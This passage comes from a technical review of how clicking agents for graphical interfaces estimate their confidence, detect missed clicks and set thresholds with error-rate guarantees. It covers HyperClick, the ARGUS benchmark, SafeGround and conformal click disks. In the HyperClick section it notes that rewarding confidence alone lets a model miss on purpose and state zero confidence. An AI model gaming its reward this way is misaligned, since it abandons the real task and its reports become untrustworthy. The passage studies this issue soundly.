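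Tao and colleagues tested it on locating icons on screens where every element has a label. The labels let them sort wrong clicks into types, which had different sharpness profiles. They also found that cropping the screenshot around the relevant area improved both the clicks and the model's confidence without retraining.

Li and colleagues computed a version of this score from the gap between the two leading candidates for each digit. Its AUROC was between 0.72 and 0.83, close to that of the average probability of the coordinate digits. Their version seems to leave out the smoothness in the original definition, so the comparison may understate how well the original score works.

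### Training a model to state a spatial confidence

Training can improve a clicking agent's stated confidence. In *Enhancing Trustworthy GUI Grounding via Self-Critiqued Reinforcement Learning* (first published in October 2025), Zhang, Fu and colleagues used a method they call HyperClick to train Qwen2.5-VL (3B and 7B) to write a confidence between 0 and 1 after each click.

The training target for the confidence depends on where the click lands. It is 1 at the centre of the target, falls along a bell curve towards the edges and is 0 anywhere outside the box:

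target = exp(−½ × [(dx / σx)² + (dy / σy)²])

Here dx and dy are the click's distances from the centre, and σx and σy are a quarter of the box's width and height. Halfway from the centre of a button to its right edge, the target confidence is 0.61. Just inside the edge it is 0.14, although the click still works. If an agent's clicks were spread evenly over the box, they would all succeed, but the agent would learn an average confidence of about 0.36. The confidence therefore measures how well centred a click is, and Zhang and colleagues make clear that they do not intend it as a probability of success.

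The reward gives one point for a correctly formatted reply, one point for a hit and 1 − (confidence − target)² for the confidence. As with the Brier reward, the point for a hit keeps the model from missing on purpose and stating a confidence of 0. When Zhang and colleagues rewarded only the confidence, accuracy on ScreenSpot-v2 fell to 2.1%. If every hit is treated as perfectly centred, an agent that hits with probability p and states p as its confidence averages 1 + p² on the hit and confidence terms, while an agent that misses on purpose and states 0 gets 1.

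Accuracy on ScreenSpot-v2 was also slightly higher with the full reward (93.7%) than when the model earned points only for hits (92.3%). On ScreenSpot-Pro, the 7B model had a calibration error of 0.249, compared with between 0.481 and 0.631 for three untrained models that were asked in a follow-up message to state their confidence.

Part of that improvement comes from better clicking. The base model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, had a calibration error of 0.631 and an accuracy of 26.8%, so its average confidence was near 0.90 if it was overconfident throughout. At that confidence, the trained model's accuracy of 48.2% would give an error of about 0.42. The rest of the drop, to 0.249, comes from changes in confidence, and an error of 0.249 is still large. Zhang and colleagues don't report how well the confidence ranks hits above misses, so it can't be compared directly with PACE.

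They checked whether the confidence depends on the click by inserting different positions into the model's reply and having the model give a confidence for each. In the screenshots they show, confidence was high around the correct element and low elsewhere. This is encouraging because Yang and colleagues found that, in most cases, swapping a VL-Calibration model's answer hardly changed its confidence. However, a few example screenshots are weaker evidence than Yang and colleagues' measurements over thousands of cases.

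The stated number is also noisy. When Zhang and colleagues had the 7B model rate the same click eight times with random sampling, the variance was about 0.02, which is a standard deviation of about 0.14. They describe this as stable, but it is enough to move a click's rating across a threshold.

### Twenty-seven scores on the same clicks

Most studies so far promote a single method. In June 2026, Kumar and colleagues compared 27 scores on four open models and four datasets in a benchmark called ARGUS. The models were Qwen2.5-VL with 7 and 72 billion parameters and two specialised clicking agents, UI-TARS-1.5-7B and POINTS-GUI-G-8B. The datasets were both ScreenSpot benchmarks and two harder collections of desktop screenshots, OSWorld-G and UI-Vision. Accuracy ranged from 15% to 96% across the 16 combinations of model and dataset.

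Scores that use hidden states came first in 13 of the 16. The table gives the AUROC of the best method of each kind on ScreenSpot-Pro. These values are slightly inflated because the best method was picked after the results were in.

| Signal | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | POINTS-GUI-G-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Token probabilities | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
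| Attention weights | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Agreement among samples | 0.82 | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.64 |
| Agreement and probabilities combined | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| Altered wording or image | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| Asking the model | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.62 |

The hidden-state scores vary little across the four models, while agreement among repeated clicks ranges from a good predictor of misses to a useless one. Agreement scored only 0.51 for the 72B model, which looks like an anomaly because it scored 0.73 to 0.77 for the same model on the other three datasets. Kumar and colleagues attribute much of the drop to the model's size, but a fault in that one set of samples could also explain it.

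The classifiers are steadier, but they must be trained on clicks with known outcomes. For ScreenSpot-Pro, this takes about 300 labelled examples from the same model and benchmark. Kumar and colleagues did not test whether a classifier trained on one benchmark works on another. PACE needs no labels, but nobody appears to have compared it with the classifiers on the same clicks.

How a hidden-state score is computed also affects how well it works. A density estimate based only on the distance from successful clicks had AUROCs between 0.39 and 0.58, around chance. Subtracting the distance from a general background set raised them to between 0.68 and 0.86, with a gain in all 16 combinations. Loosening the definition of a hit by adding a margin of 5 or 10 pixels around each target did not change the best method in any combination.

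### Does the best score for one agent suit another?

Kumar and colleagues tested whether developers can safely rely on published rankings to choose a score. They ranked the 27 methods separately for each combination of model and dataset, then computed the Spearman correlation between every two rankings. The correlation is 1 if two rankings have the same order, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

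Across all 120 pairs of open combinations, the average was 0.705. It was 0.79 for pairs with the same model and different datasets, and 0.69 for pairs with the same dataset and different models. The highest value, 0.969, was for POINTS-GUI-G on ScreenSpot-Pro and OSWorld-G. A developer who has found the best score for an open agent on one kind of screen can therefore expect that score to do well on another, but should check again after changing the model.

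Published rankings from open models offer no such help for commercial models. Kumar and colleagues ranked the eight methods that don't need access to a model's internals on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and compared each ranking with the one for the 72B Qwen model on the same dataset. The average correlation over the twelve pairs was 0.08 (95% interval −0.22 to 0.37).

The same eight methods gave an average correlation of 0.62 between open models, so the smaller number of methods does not explain the near-zero average between the open model and the commercial ones. Individual correlations ranged from −0.76, for GPT-5.4 on OSWorld-G, to 0.88, for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on UI-Vision. A ranking of only eight methods can change easily, and the comparison uses a single open model, including its anomalous samples on ScreenSpot-Pro. The commercial models also agreed little with one another,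 with an average correlation of 0.13. In any case, the developer has to label some clicks from the commercial model and test the scores on them.

### A near miss and a wild miss

Suppose a button is 100 pixels wide and 25 high. One click lands 10 pixels past its right edge, and another lands 1,000 pixels from its centre. Miss detection counts both as misses, regardless of distance. To measure severity, Kumar and colleagues divide each click's distance from the centre by the square root of the button's area, here 50, which gives 1.2 for the first click and 20 for the second. They then take log(1 + normalized distance), which gives 0.79 and 3.04, and test how well each score ranks misses by this value.

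The same method was best at both detecting misses and ranking them in only 2 of the 16 open combinations. Hidden-state scores were best at detection in 13 combinations but at ranking in only 4. In 11, the best ranking came from a method that compares several replies, obtained through repeated sampling, reworded instructions or altered screenshots.

A likely reason is that the hidden-state classifiers learn from labels that record only hit or miss, so they aren't trained to distinguish a 10-pixel miss from a 1,000-pixel one. Repeated clicks give some information about distance, since clicks scattered across the whole screen suggest a larger error than clicks clustered around a toolbar. For the commercial models, the same method performed best on both tasks in 9 of 12 combinations, but there were only eight methods to choose from.

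PACE involves a similar trade-off. Its place weights put most of the weight on the hundreds digit, which makes large errors easier to catch but can make small ones harder. Li and colleagues grouped the misses on ScreenSpot-Pro by distance and compared each group with all the hits. For misses of 150 steps or more, the AUROC for EvoCUA-8B was 0.92 with place weights and 0.86 with equal weights. For misses of under 50 steps, it was 0.79 with place weights and 0.83 with equal weights. UGround-V1-7B showed the same reversal, but MAI-UI-8B did not.

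A click's distance from its target is only a rough guide to the harm it does. A click 1,000 pixels away may land on an empty part of the page and do nothing, while one 20 pixels away may hit Delete instead of Archive. Near misses may be the greater risk for an agent that works in dense toolbars. Kumar and colleagues also use the scores to draw a disk around each click that should contain the target's centre, but the disk doesn't show which other controls lie inside it.

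### Can commercial models tell?

Without access to a model's internals, the main ways to predict a miss are to ask the model for its confidence or to repeat the click. The table gives accuracy and two AUROCs for each commercial model in ARGUS. The first AUROC is for the confidence the model states with its click, and the second is for agreement, the share of five repeated clicks that land within 50 pixels of the original.

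| | ScreenSpot-v2 | ScreenSpot-Pro | OSWorld-G | UI-Vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, accuracy | 87% | 37% | 67% | 49% |
| GPT-5.4, stated | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5.4, agreement | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, accuracy | 45% | 34% | 36% | 37% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, stated | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, agreement | 0.51 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
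| Gemini 3.1 Pro, accuracy | 45% | 31% | 31% | 44% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, stated | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.64 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, agreement | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.79 |

Agreement is the best of the eight methods in six of the twelve combinations of model and dataset. In the other six, the best method is a form of stated confidence, either the one in the table or one from a follow-up question. Apart from Gemini's, most of these scores are modest.

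The accuracies are low because Kumar and colleagues gave each model one attempt without tools, so that all models faced the same conditions. GPT-5.4 hit 36.7% of the ScreenSpot-Pro targets in this test, compared with 85.4% when it could crop and zoom repeatedly. The results therefore describe how well the models judge a first guess. Misses that remain after zooming may be harder to detect, because zooming probably removes those caused by a blurry view.

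### The strange case of Gemini

Gemini's AUROC of 0.966 on ScreenSpot-v2 is the highest in the benchmark, although it hit only 44.7% of the targets. Kumar and colleagues investigated the result and concluded that the signal is credible. Of the 273 usable clicks, 148 had a confidence of practically zero, and 2% of these hit. The other 125 had an average confidence of about 0.94, and 95% hit. Taken at face value, Gemini's confidence separated hits from misses almost perfectly.

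Gemini 3.1 Pro's low accuracy is the first reason to doubt its result. GPT-5.4 hit 87% of the targets on this benchmark and the small Qwen2.5-VL-7B hit 88%, so it is hard to believe that Gemini could not find more than half of these everyday buttons and links. A fault in how it wrote its answers seems more likely.

According to the paper's notes on the protocol, Gemini left out the confidence number in about half of its replies and mixed two coordinate scales in about 10% of those that contained a click. Kumar and colleagues state that their software recorded both faults as missing values. But dropping every reply without a confidence number would have left only about 150 of the 300 sampled tasks, and the analysis scored 273. Of those, 148 clicks (54%) had practically zero confidence, which is close to the share of replies that lacked a number. A later step may have turned the missing numbers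 into the lowest confidence. If the same incomplete replies also tended to contain bad clicks, the score would detect malformed replies almost perfectly, regardless of how well Gemini could assess its reading of the screen.

This explanation is an inference, and some evidence doesn't fit it well. Confidence from a separate follow-up question also reached 0.959, and comparing clicks on altered copies of the screenshot reached 0.875, so the signal doesn't come only from one missing number. A malformed click could still cause both results, since a model that sees its own garbled answer may well rate it low. The agreement score was only 0.60, so Gemini's misses were nearly as repeatable as its hits. That suggests a systematic fault, as one would expect if Gemini kept writing positions in the wrong form. The one-attempt protocol may have lowered Gemini's accuracy, but it doesn't by itself explain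 why the confidence separates hits from misses so well.

Kumar and colleagues have released the individual replies, so anyone can check the explanation by counting how many of the 148 include a confidence. Until someone does, the 0.966 is weak evidence that Gemini can tell when it will miss. The numbers for OSWorld-G and ScreenSpot-Pro should be read with the same caution, because the missing confidences affected Gemini's replies generally.

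Averaged over the four datasets, stated confidence in a single reply had an AUROC of 0.684 for the three commercial models, 0.597 for the two general Qwen models and 0.539 for the two specialised agents. Kumar and colleagues suggest that frontier models may be better at judging themselves, but most of the commercial models' lead over the Qwen models comes from Gemini. Without it, the commercial average falls to 0.613. The specialised agents probably did worst because stating a confidence is an instruction outside their specialty. Zhang and colleagues note that UI-TARS, after heavy training on screens, follows such instructions relatively poorly.

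None of these studies covers commercial models newer than GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Kim and Moon's tests on damaged images included Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Terra but did not involve clicking. Kim and Moon obtained answer probabilities from GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Luna, so it may be possible to compute a score like PACE for these two. The models would have to write each digit of a position as a separate token and return probabilities for the digits they did not choose.

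## How is the threshold for acting chosen, and can an error rate be guaranteed?

An agent with a confidence score still needs a threshold, above which it acts and below which it asks, declines or hands over. A developer can set the threshold by weighing the harm of errors against the burden of asking questions, or can use past cases with known outcomes to keep the error rate among the agent's actions below a chosen limit. Thresholds set on past cases can come with a mathematical guarantee, but it holds only on average and only for new cases that resemble the past ones. In the main study on clicks, the lowest permitted error rate was 34%, which is far too high for payments.

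### The cost of a mistake and the cost of a question

Suppose that a wrong action costs C, a question to the user costs a, and a correct action costs nothing. If the agent is right with probability p, acting costs (1 − p) × C on average and asking costs a. Acting is cheaper when (1 − p) × C is less than a, which means

p > 1 − a/C

An agent should act only when the expected cost of a mistake is lower than the cost of asking a question. C. K. Chow published this reject rule in 1970. If a question costs 1 and a wrong payment costs 50, the agent should pay only when it is more than 98% confident. At 97%, paying would cost 1.5 on average, more than the question. A wrong click that is easy to undo might cost only 2, so the agent should click whenever it is more than 50% confident.

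The rule allows different thresholds for different actions. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a general form in which the penalty for abstaining varies from case to case, and the penalty for an error can vary in the same way. An agent could therefore use a threshold of 50% for opening a tab and 98% for pressing Pay.

The formula assumes that a question always prevents the error. If the user catches only half of the wrong amounts, asking prevents only half of the expected loss, and the threshold for making the payment falls to 1 − 1/(0.5 × 50), or 96%. Asking a user who approves everything takes their time without preventing any errors.

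### Why the rule needs calibrated confidence

The agent can only use its own estimate of p. If it makes 1,000 payments and is 99% confident in each, the rule tells it to pay every time, at an expected cost of 500 (ten errors at 50 each). If it is right only 95% of the time, it makes 50 errors, which cost 2,500, whereas asking every time would have cost 1,000. Underconfidence also raises the cost. An agent that is right 99% of the time but only 90% confident will ask 1,000 questions at a total cost of 1,000, whereas paying without asking would have cost 500.

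*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) states that Chow's rule is optimal only if the exact probabilities are known, which is impossible in practice. However, the confidence only has to be on the correct side of the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of an 80% threshold, where it makes no difference whether the true probability is 88% or 96%. For a payment, though, the agent has to tell 97% from 99%, and checking that it can takes hundreds of labelled cases.

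Calibration alone does not help an agent decide which cases to ask about if every case gets the same confidence. Suppose the two models that each read 80 of 100 invoice totals correctly receive a penalty of 10 for an error and 1 for a question, so the threshold for acting is 90%. The model that always states 80% asks about all 100 invoices, for a total penalty of 100. The other model acts on the 60 invoices where it states 95%, makes three errors and asks about the remaining 40, for a total penalty of 70.

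### A permitted error rate is a weaker rule

Few developers can quantify the harm of a wrong click. Most methods instead use a permitted error rate, such as 5% of the actions the agent takes by itself. This rate is easier to specify, but it limits only the average error, so the agent can still take individual actions that are not worth the risk.

The agent described earlier misreads nine of 900 clean invoices and 30 of 100 poor scans. If it pays all 1,000, its error rate is 3.9%, which is within a 5% limit, but at 50 per error the mistakes cost 1,950. Under Chow's rule, the agent pays the clean invoices and asks about the scans. This costs 450 for the nine errors and 100 for the questions, or 550 in total. A developer who uses a permitted error rate should therefore set it separately for actions with very different costs.

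### SafeGround: from ten clicks to one score

Wang, Fan and Wang (2026), in *SafeGround*, applied the idea of a permitted error rate to clicking. The method needs only the model's output, so it also works without access to token probabilities. It has two parts, a score for how uncertain a click is and a procedure for choosing the threshold. The software computes the score as follows:

1. It runs the model ten times on the same screenshot and instruction, with enough randomness for the clicks to differ. One of the ten, picked at random, is the click that the agent would make.
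2. It divides the screenshot into patches of 14 by 14 pixels and computes the share of the ten clicks in each patch.
3. It drops patches whose share is at most 0.3 times the highest share, then joins patches that touch along an edge into regions. The score of a region is the average share of its patches.
4. It computes three measures of how dispersed the regions are and combines them with fixed weights.

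Suppose that six clicks land in one patch, three in a distant patch and one in a third. The third patch has a share of 0.1, below the cutoff of 0.18, so two regions remain with scores of 0.6 and 0.3. The three measures are:

- Top-candidate ambiguity is 1 minus the relative gap between the two leading regions, so 1 − (0.6 − 0.3)/0.6 = 0.5.
- Informational dispersion is the entropy of the regions' relative scores (here 2/3 and 1/3), divided by its maximum. It is 0.92.
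- Concentration deficit is 1 minus the sum of the squared relative scores, so 1 − (4/9 + 1/9) = 0.44.

With weights of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, the combined uncertainty is 0.55. If all ten clicks had landed in one patch, it would be 0.02.

The score depends heavily on whether the clicks land in touching patches. If ten clicks are scattered over a wide button so that no two are in touching patches, the uncertainty is 0.94, although every click would work. If five clicks land on Archive and five on Delete in the patch next to it, the software joins the two patches into one region, and the uncertainty is only 0.10.

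On ScreenSpot-Pro, the score had an AUROC between 0.63 and 0.82 for six open clicking models. It did better than average token probability on all four models for which both were available. No single measure was best for every model, and top-candidate ambiguity was the strongest for one but slightly worse than chance for another. The score also depends on variety among the samples. For Holo1.5-3B, one of the six, the AUROC was 0.81 with the standard amount of randomness and 0.68 with much less.

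### Two errors in a hundred do not prove 5%

To choose the threshold, Wang and colleagues set aside tasks with known targets as calibration data. Their main experiment used a fifth of ScreenSpot-Pro, about 316 tasks. For any candidate threshold, the software counts how many clicks on these tasks it would accept and how many of the accepted clicks missed the target.

Suppose a threshold would accept 100 clicks, of which 2 missed. The observed error rate is 2%, but another 100 clicks from the same agent might have included four or five misses. The Clopper-Pearson bound allows for this by finding the highest true error rate at which a result at least as good as the observed one would still occur at least 5% of the time. If the true rate were 5%, two or fewer misses would occur about 12% of the time, so the result doesn't rule out 5%. That chance falls to 5% at a true rate of about 6.2%, which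 is therefore the one-sided 95% upper limit, and the threshold does not meet a 5% target.

The calculation assumes that the number of errors among the accepted clicks follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in a series of coin tosses. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) proves that this assumption holds for a threshold fixed in advance, if the cases are independent and come from the same source.

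The bound makes strict targets expensive to certify. The table shows how many accepted clicks a developer needs to meet a 5% target.

| Misses among the accepted clicks | Accepted clicks needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 59 |
| 1 | 93 |
| 2 | 124 |

Certifying a 2% error target requires at least 149 accepted clicks with no misses. For the 900 clean invoices with nine errors, the upper limit on the error rate is about 1.7%, which would meet the 2% target, but only after someone had checked all 900 readings. No amount of checking would certify a 0.5% target, because no threshold can remove the nine misread invoices.

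### Does searching for the loosest threshold need a correction?

*SafeGround*'s algorithm treats every uncertainty value in the calibration data as a possible threshold. It computes the 95% limit for each one and keeps the loosest threshold that passes, so that the agent acts as often as possible. But the 95% applies to a single threshold chosen before seeing the outcomes. Searching hundreds of thresholds makes it more likely that one will pass by luck, and the algorithm doesn't make the correction this requires.

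Suppose, for example, that the uncertainty score is useless and the true error rate is just above 5% at every threshold, so none should pass a 5% target. With 150 labelled clicks, ordered from least to most uncertain, the search finds a passing threshold only if there are no misses in the first 59, at most one in the first 93 or at most two in the first 124. Each of these has about a 5% chance, but the chance of at least one is about 9%, and more labelled clicks would raise it further. The harm here is limited because the agent's error rate barely exceeds the target. If the true rate were 10%, the chance of passing would be well under 1%.

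Wang and colleagues randomly split their data 100 times, and the average error rate on the test clicks stayed below the target. The 95% refers to how often individual splits meet the target, which an average doesn't show. I think the guarantee is unproven as stated, but the true error rate is unlikely to be far above the target on screens like those in the calibration data.

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021), the framework that SafeGround cites, already contains the correction. It treats each candidate threshold as a hypothesis to test, and describes two ways to limit the chance that even one bad threshold passes. The method does not assume that stricter thresholds are always safer, because loosening a threshold can raise or lower the error rate among accepted cases.

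The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% allowed chance of a wrong upper limit by the number of thresholds tested. With 20 thresholds, each gets 0.25%. The upper limit on the error rate after two errors in 100 clicks then rises from 6.2% to 9.7%, and showing that the error rate is below 5% takes 117 clicks without an error instead of 59.

Fixed-sequence testing avoids this drawback. The developer fixes the thresholds and their order without looking at the calibration data, tests each at the full 5% level and stops at the first failure. A bad threshold can pass only if the first bad one in the order passes, and the chance of that is at most 5%. SafeGround's search doesn't have this protection because it continues past failures.

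Testing thresholds in the natural order, from strict to loose, usually fails at once, because the strictest threshold accepts too few clicks to certify anything. *I-CALM* (2026) instead starts from several preset points and divides the 5% among them. *Certified by Abstention* (Balaji, 2026) starts at a point where enough cases should be accepted for a pass to be possible. Balaji tested this method on seven small text models that solved school mathematics problems, with 67 to 158 labelled problems each. The target was three quarters of the model's own error rate, with a 90% guarantee. The share of answers accepted averaged 5% with the Bonferroni correction and 16% with Balaji's method.

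Dong and Shinnou make the same mistake as SafeGround. Their proof divides the error allowance among thresholds fixed in advance, but their printed algorithm tests every observed score at the full allowance. Wang, Ye and colleagues (*Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, 2026) give an exact example in which a related rule exceeds its target because it keeps the largest passing threshold. That rule uses no confidence limit and aims to control only an average over calibration sets, so the example does not directly refute SafeGround.

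Even with a correct procedure, a threshold that passes can be more likely than not to have a true error rate above the target. The 90% or 95% confidence level covers every calibration set the developer might have drawn, including those for which no threshold passes, where the agent never acts and so makes no errors. Balaji simulated a case in which a threshold passed in only 0.4% of draws, and in 69% of those the true error rate was above the target. The procedure was still valid, because it failed in far fewer than 10% of all draws. The excess was typically small, at 4% to 12% of the target. Still, a developer has reason to be suspicious when a strict target was unlikely to pass but did.

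### What a permitted error rate of 34% means

In the SafeGround experiment, a small open model made the click when its uncertainty was below the threshold, and the stronger Gemini-3-pro made it otherwise. Gemini alone hit 53.28% of the ScreenSpot-Pro targets. The table gives the combined system's accuracy in percent at three permitted error rates. A dash means that no threshold passed.

| Small model | Alone | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
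|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holo1.5-7B | 52.41 | 58.66 | 55.73 | 52.41 |
| Holo1.5-3B | 45.45 | 53.44 | 52.02 | 47.35 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 41.58 | 53.68 | 53.04 | 47.91 |
| GUI-Actor-2.5VL-7B | 45.69 | 55.18 | 53.60 | 49.17 |
| GUI-Actor-2VL-7B | 40.79 | 55.18 | 53.99 | 50.67 |
| GTA1-7B | 46.88 | – | – | 49.96 |

The best result is 58.66%, 5.38 points above Gemini alone. The two models must miss different targets, since otherwise combining them could not beat both. At a permitted error rate of 50%, Holo1.5-7B accepts everything because its error rate is below that limit.

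Gemini-3-pro's accuracy may be understated. The prompt told it to give pixel positions and not to use a scale from 0 to 1,000, and Kumar and colleagues later saw Gemini 3.1 Pro mix two coordinate scales in some replies. If Gemini-3-pro did the same here, a better prompt would reduce the combined system's lead over it.

A permitted error rate of 0.34 means that up to 34 of every 100 clicks the small model makes without help may miss. At that rate, an agent whose tasks each need ten such clicks would finish about 1.6% of them without a miss, assuming misses are independent. If a wrong click has a loss of 2 and asking a question has a loss of 1, acting at a 34% error rate has an expected loss of 0.68, so it is still better than asking. For a wrong payment with a loss of 50, the expected loss is 17, so asking is better.

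The permitted error rate also applies only to the clicks that the small model keeps, so the clicks it hands over have no guarantee. Even at its best, the whole system misses 41% of targets. An accepted click is therefore "safe" only in the sense that it is safer than the others.

*SafeGround* acknowledges that very strict targets can be unattainable because some wrong clicks have low uncertainty. The paper reasonably presents this as a safeguard, since the developer learns before deployment that the target is out of reach. For example, a developer who sets a 5% target and gets no threshold knows not to let the model click on its own on such screens.

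### Split conformal prediction and click disks

Another kind of guarantee gives a region that probably contains the target, instead of deciding whether to accept the click. Split conformal prediction builds such a region from past errors:

1. The developer collects clicks with known targets and measures the distance from each click to the centre of its target.
2. They sort the distances. With 99 clicks and a goal of 90%, they take the 90th smallest.
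3. They draw a disk with this radius around each new click.

This works because, if the new click comes from the same source as the 99 old ones, its distance is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the distances are sorted from smallest to largest. It has a 90% chance of being in the first 90 places, in which case the target's centre is inside the disk. The argument makes no assumption about the model or how its errors are distributed.

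Here "coverage" means the share of disks that contain the target's centre, not the share of cases on which an agent acts. The 90% coverage is an average over possible calibration sets. With 99 calibration clicks, a particular developer's coverage will typically be between about 87% and 93%.

Kumar and colleagues computed these disks for the models in ARGUS. At 90% coverage, the fixed radius for the four open models ranged from 132 to 269 pixels on ScreenSpot-v2 and from 833 to 1,547 pixels on ScreenSpot-Pro. On a 3840×2160 display, a disk centred on the screen covers about a quarter of it at a radius of 833 pixels and almost three quarters at 1,547. The guarantee holds, but an agent can't use it to decide whether a click is safe, because the disk also contains most of the other controls.

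The disks are this large because the models often miss. The best of the four open models hit only 58% of the ScreenSpot-Pro targets, so a disk that contains the target for 90% of clicks must also contain it for many of the misses, some of which land far away.

The disk's radius can also grow with the model's uncertainty about the click. This shrank the average radius from 1,469 to 1,076 pixels for UI-TARS-1.5-7B on ScreenSpot-Pro, and from 743 to 481 for POINTS-GUI-G-8B on the desktop screenshots of OSWorld-G. Coverage stayed within about one percentage point of 90% in most cases. A third version, which learns the radius by regression, exceeded the coverage goal by 3 to 5 percentage points and needed larger disks.

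Gemini 3.1 Pro's disks on ScreenSpot-Pro fell slightly short of their goals of 95%, 90% and 80%, containing the target in 92.6%, 88.4% and 79.5% of cases. Kumar and colleagues take this as a sign that the calibration clicks differed from the test clicks. I doubt it, because they split the same data at random many times, which should make the two sets alike. The shortfall may instead come from their formula, which takes the plain 90% quantile of the distances, without the small adjustment in the counting argument. With only 60 calibration clicks, that would give about 93.5%, 88.7% and 79%, close to what they found. I am guessing that the calibration set was that small, based on the 300 tasks they sampled for Gemini on ScreenSpot-v2.

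### When the screens change

Both kinds of guarantee assume exchangeability, meaning that swapping calibration cases with new cases wouldn't change their joint probability. A random split of a benchmark satisfies this assumption, but the cases an agent meets in use usually don't, because a company redesigns its website, a user switches to a larger display or the developer updates the model.

A threshold calibrated on one kind of screen can fail on another. Qwen2.5-VL-7B misses about 12% of targets on the everyday screens of ScreenSpot-v2, so a developer who calibrates on them and permits 15% errors would let the model make every click by itself. The same model misses 73% of targets on the professional programs of ScreenSpot-Pro. Click disks calibrated on ScreenSpot-v2 would also be too small there, because the smallest 90% radius on ScreenSpot-Pro is three times the largest on ScreenSpot-v2.

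A good uncertainty score could in theory limit the extra errors on harder screens by rejecting more clicks there. Balaji tested this with text models, setting thresholds on school mathematics problems and applying them to six other sets of questions on science, common sense and logic. The error rate among accepted answers exceeded the target in 40 of the 45 combinations of model, score and question set where the new questions were harder, and in none of the 27 where they were easier. In the median case, that error rate was 94% of what it would have been if the model had answered every question, so the threshold barely reduced it.

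Even with unchanged screens, a developer can break the guarantee by using the score differently than during calibration. Balaji also had models write up to 32 solutions to each problem and kept the one with the highest score, but set the threshold using single solutions. For one model, the error rate among accepted answers rose from 0.87 to 1.52 times the target. An agent that samples ten clicks and makes the most confident one could have the same problem. Calibrating on outputs chosen the same way restores the guarantee, but in most of his tests the corrected threshold accepted almost nothing.

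The practical remedy is to collect new labels after every change. For example, each month someone could check a random sample of the payments the agent made by itself. If one in 50 of these payments is wrong, a sample of 59 will contain at least one error about 70% of the time.

### Many steps and rare screens

Even with a guaranteed low error rate per click, an agent can have a high error rate per task. If an agent misses 2% of its clicks and the misses are independent, it completes 20 clicks without a miss about 67% of the time. For 95% of 20-click tasks to have no misses, the error rate per click must be about 0.25%, and certifying that rate takes almost 1,200 accepted clicks without an error.

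Clicks within a task are not exchangeable either. The second screenshot shows the result of the first click, so one error can put the agent on a page where its next clicks also go wrong. The whole task is a better unit for calibration. The developer would run the agent on complete tasks, score each one by its least confident step, and count the tasks that failed. The same bound then applies, and 59 accepted tasks without a failure would certify a 5% failure rate. But each label requires a full run, and the tasks must resemble the ones users will give the agent. *SafeGround* and ARGUS tested only single clicks.

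Even when the mix of screens stays the same, an overall error guarantee can allow a high error rate on rare screens. Suppose that an agent accepts 10,000 clicks, 200 of them meant for payment buttons, and that the permitted error rate is 5%, or 500 errors. The agent could miss 80 of the 200 payment buttons and 420 of the other 9,800 targets, and the guarantee would still hold despite a 40% error rate on payments.

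The solution is to calibrate separately for each type of screen, but rare types have few labels. A fifth of ScreenSpot-Pro, for example, contains only about 14 tasks for each of its 23 programs. Even if the agent accepted all 14 and hit every target, the upper limit on its error rate in that program would be 19%.

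## When does a second look help?

A second look helps when it shows detail that the first view lacked and the result can change what the agent does. On screenshots of dense professional software, enlarging the doubtful area raises a model's accuracy by about 9 to 13 percentage points. On everyday screens the gain is at most about four points, and zooming in every time can lower accuracy. A closer view does little to prevent mistakes the model would also make on a large, sharp image.

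### What a zoom is worth

Suppose an agent reads the invoice total as 1,880 with 90% confidence. At the earlier costs of 50 for a wrong payment and 1 for a question, the agent should ask under the reject rule, because 90% is below the 98% threshold. But it can also zoom in, at a cost of 0.1. Nine times in ten, the enlarged digits raise its confidence in 1,880 to 99%. One time in ten, the third digit looks much more like a 3, and that confidence falls to 9%.

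| Option | Calculation | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pay at once | 0.1 × 50 | 5.00 |
| Ask the user | 1 | 1.00 |
| Zoom, then pay at 99% or ask at 9% | 0.1 + 0.9 × (0.01 × 50) + 0.1 × 1 | 0.65 |

Zooming is better than asking here if it costs less than 0.45. It helps only because it lets the agent pay without asking in nine cases out of ten. If the zoom instead left the agent 95% confident half the time and 85% confident the other half, the agent would ask either way, and the total cost would be 1.1.

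The average confidence in 1,880 after the zoom is 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.09, or 90%, the same as before. This always holds for a well-calibrated agent, because if it expected the zoom to raise its confidence on average, it should already be more confident. Developers can use this to check calibration. If an agent's confidence in its original reading rises on average after zooming, it was underconfident before or is overconfident afterwards.

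The calculation also assumes that the 99% is accurate. Zooming is better than asking only if fewer than about 1.8% of the readings the agent then acts on are wrong. If 5% of them are wrong, zooming costs 2.45.

The same zoom is barely worthwhile for a click that is easy to undo. If a wrong click has a loss of 2, the expected loss is 0.2 for clicking at 90% confidence and 0.218 for zooming and asking in the doubtful cases. Zooming is better only if the enlarged view also shows where the correct button is. If the agent is then 91% sure of the other button and clicks it without asking, the expected loss is about 0.14.

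### Zooming only when the guesses disagree

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *UI-Zoomer*, describe a method that decides from the model's own uncertainty whether to zoom and how far. They published it in April and it needs no training. The model answers with a box around the target, and the agent clicks the centre of the box. The method works like this:

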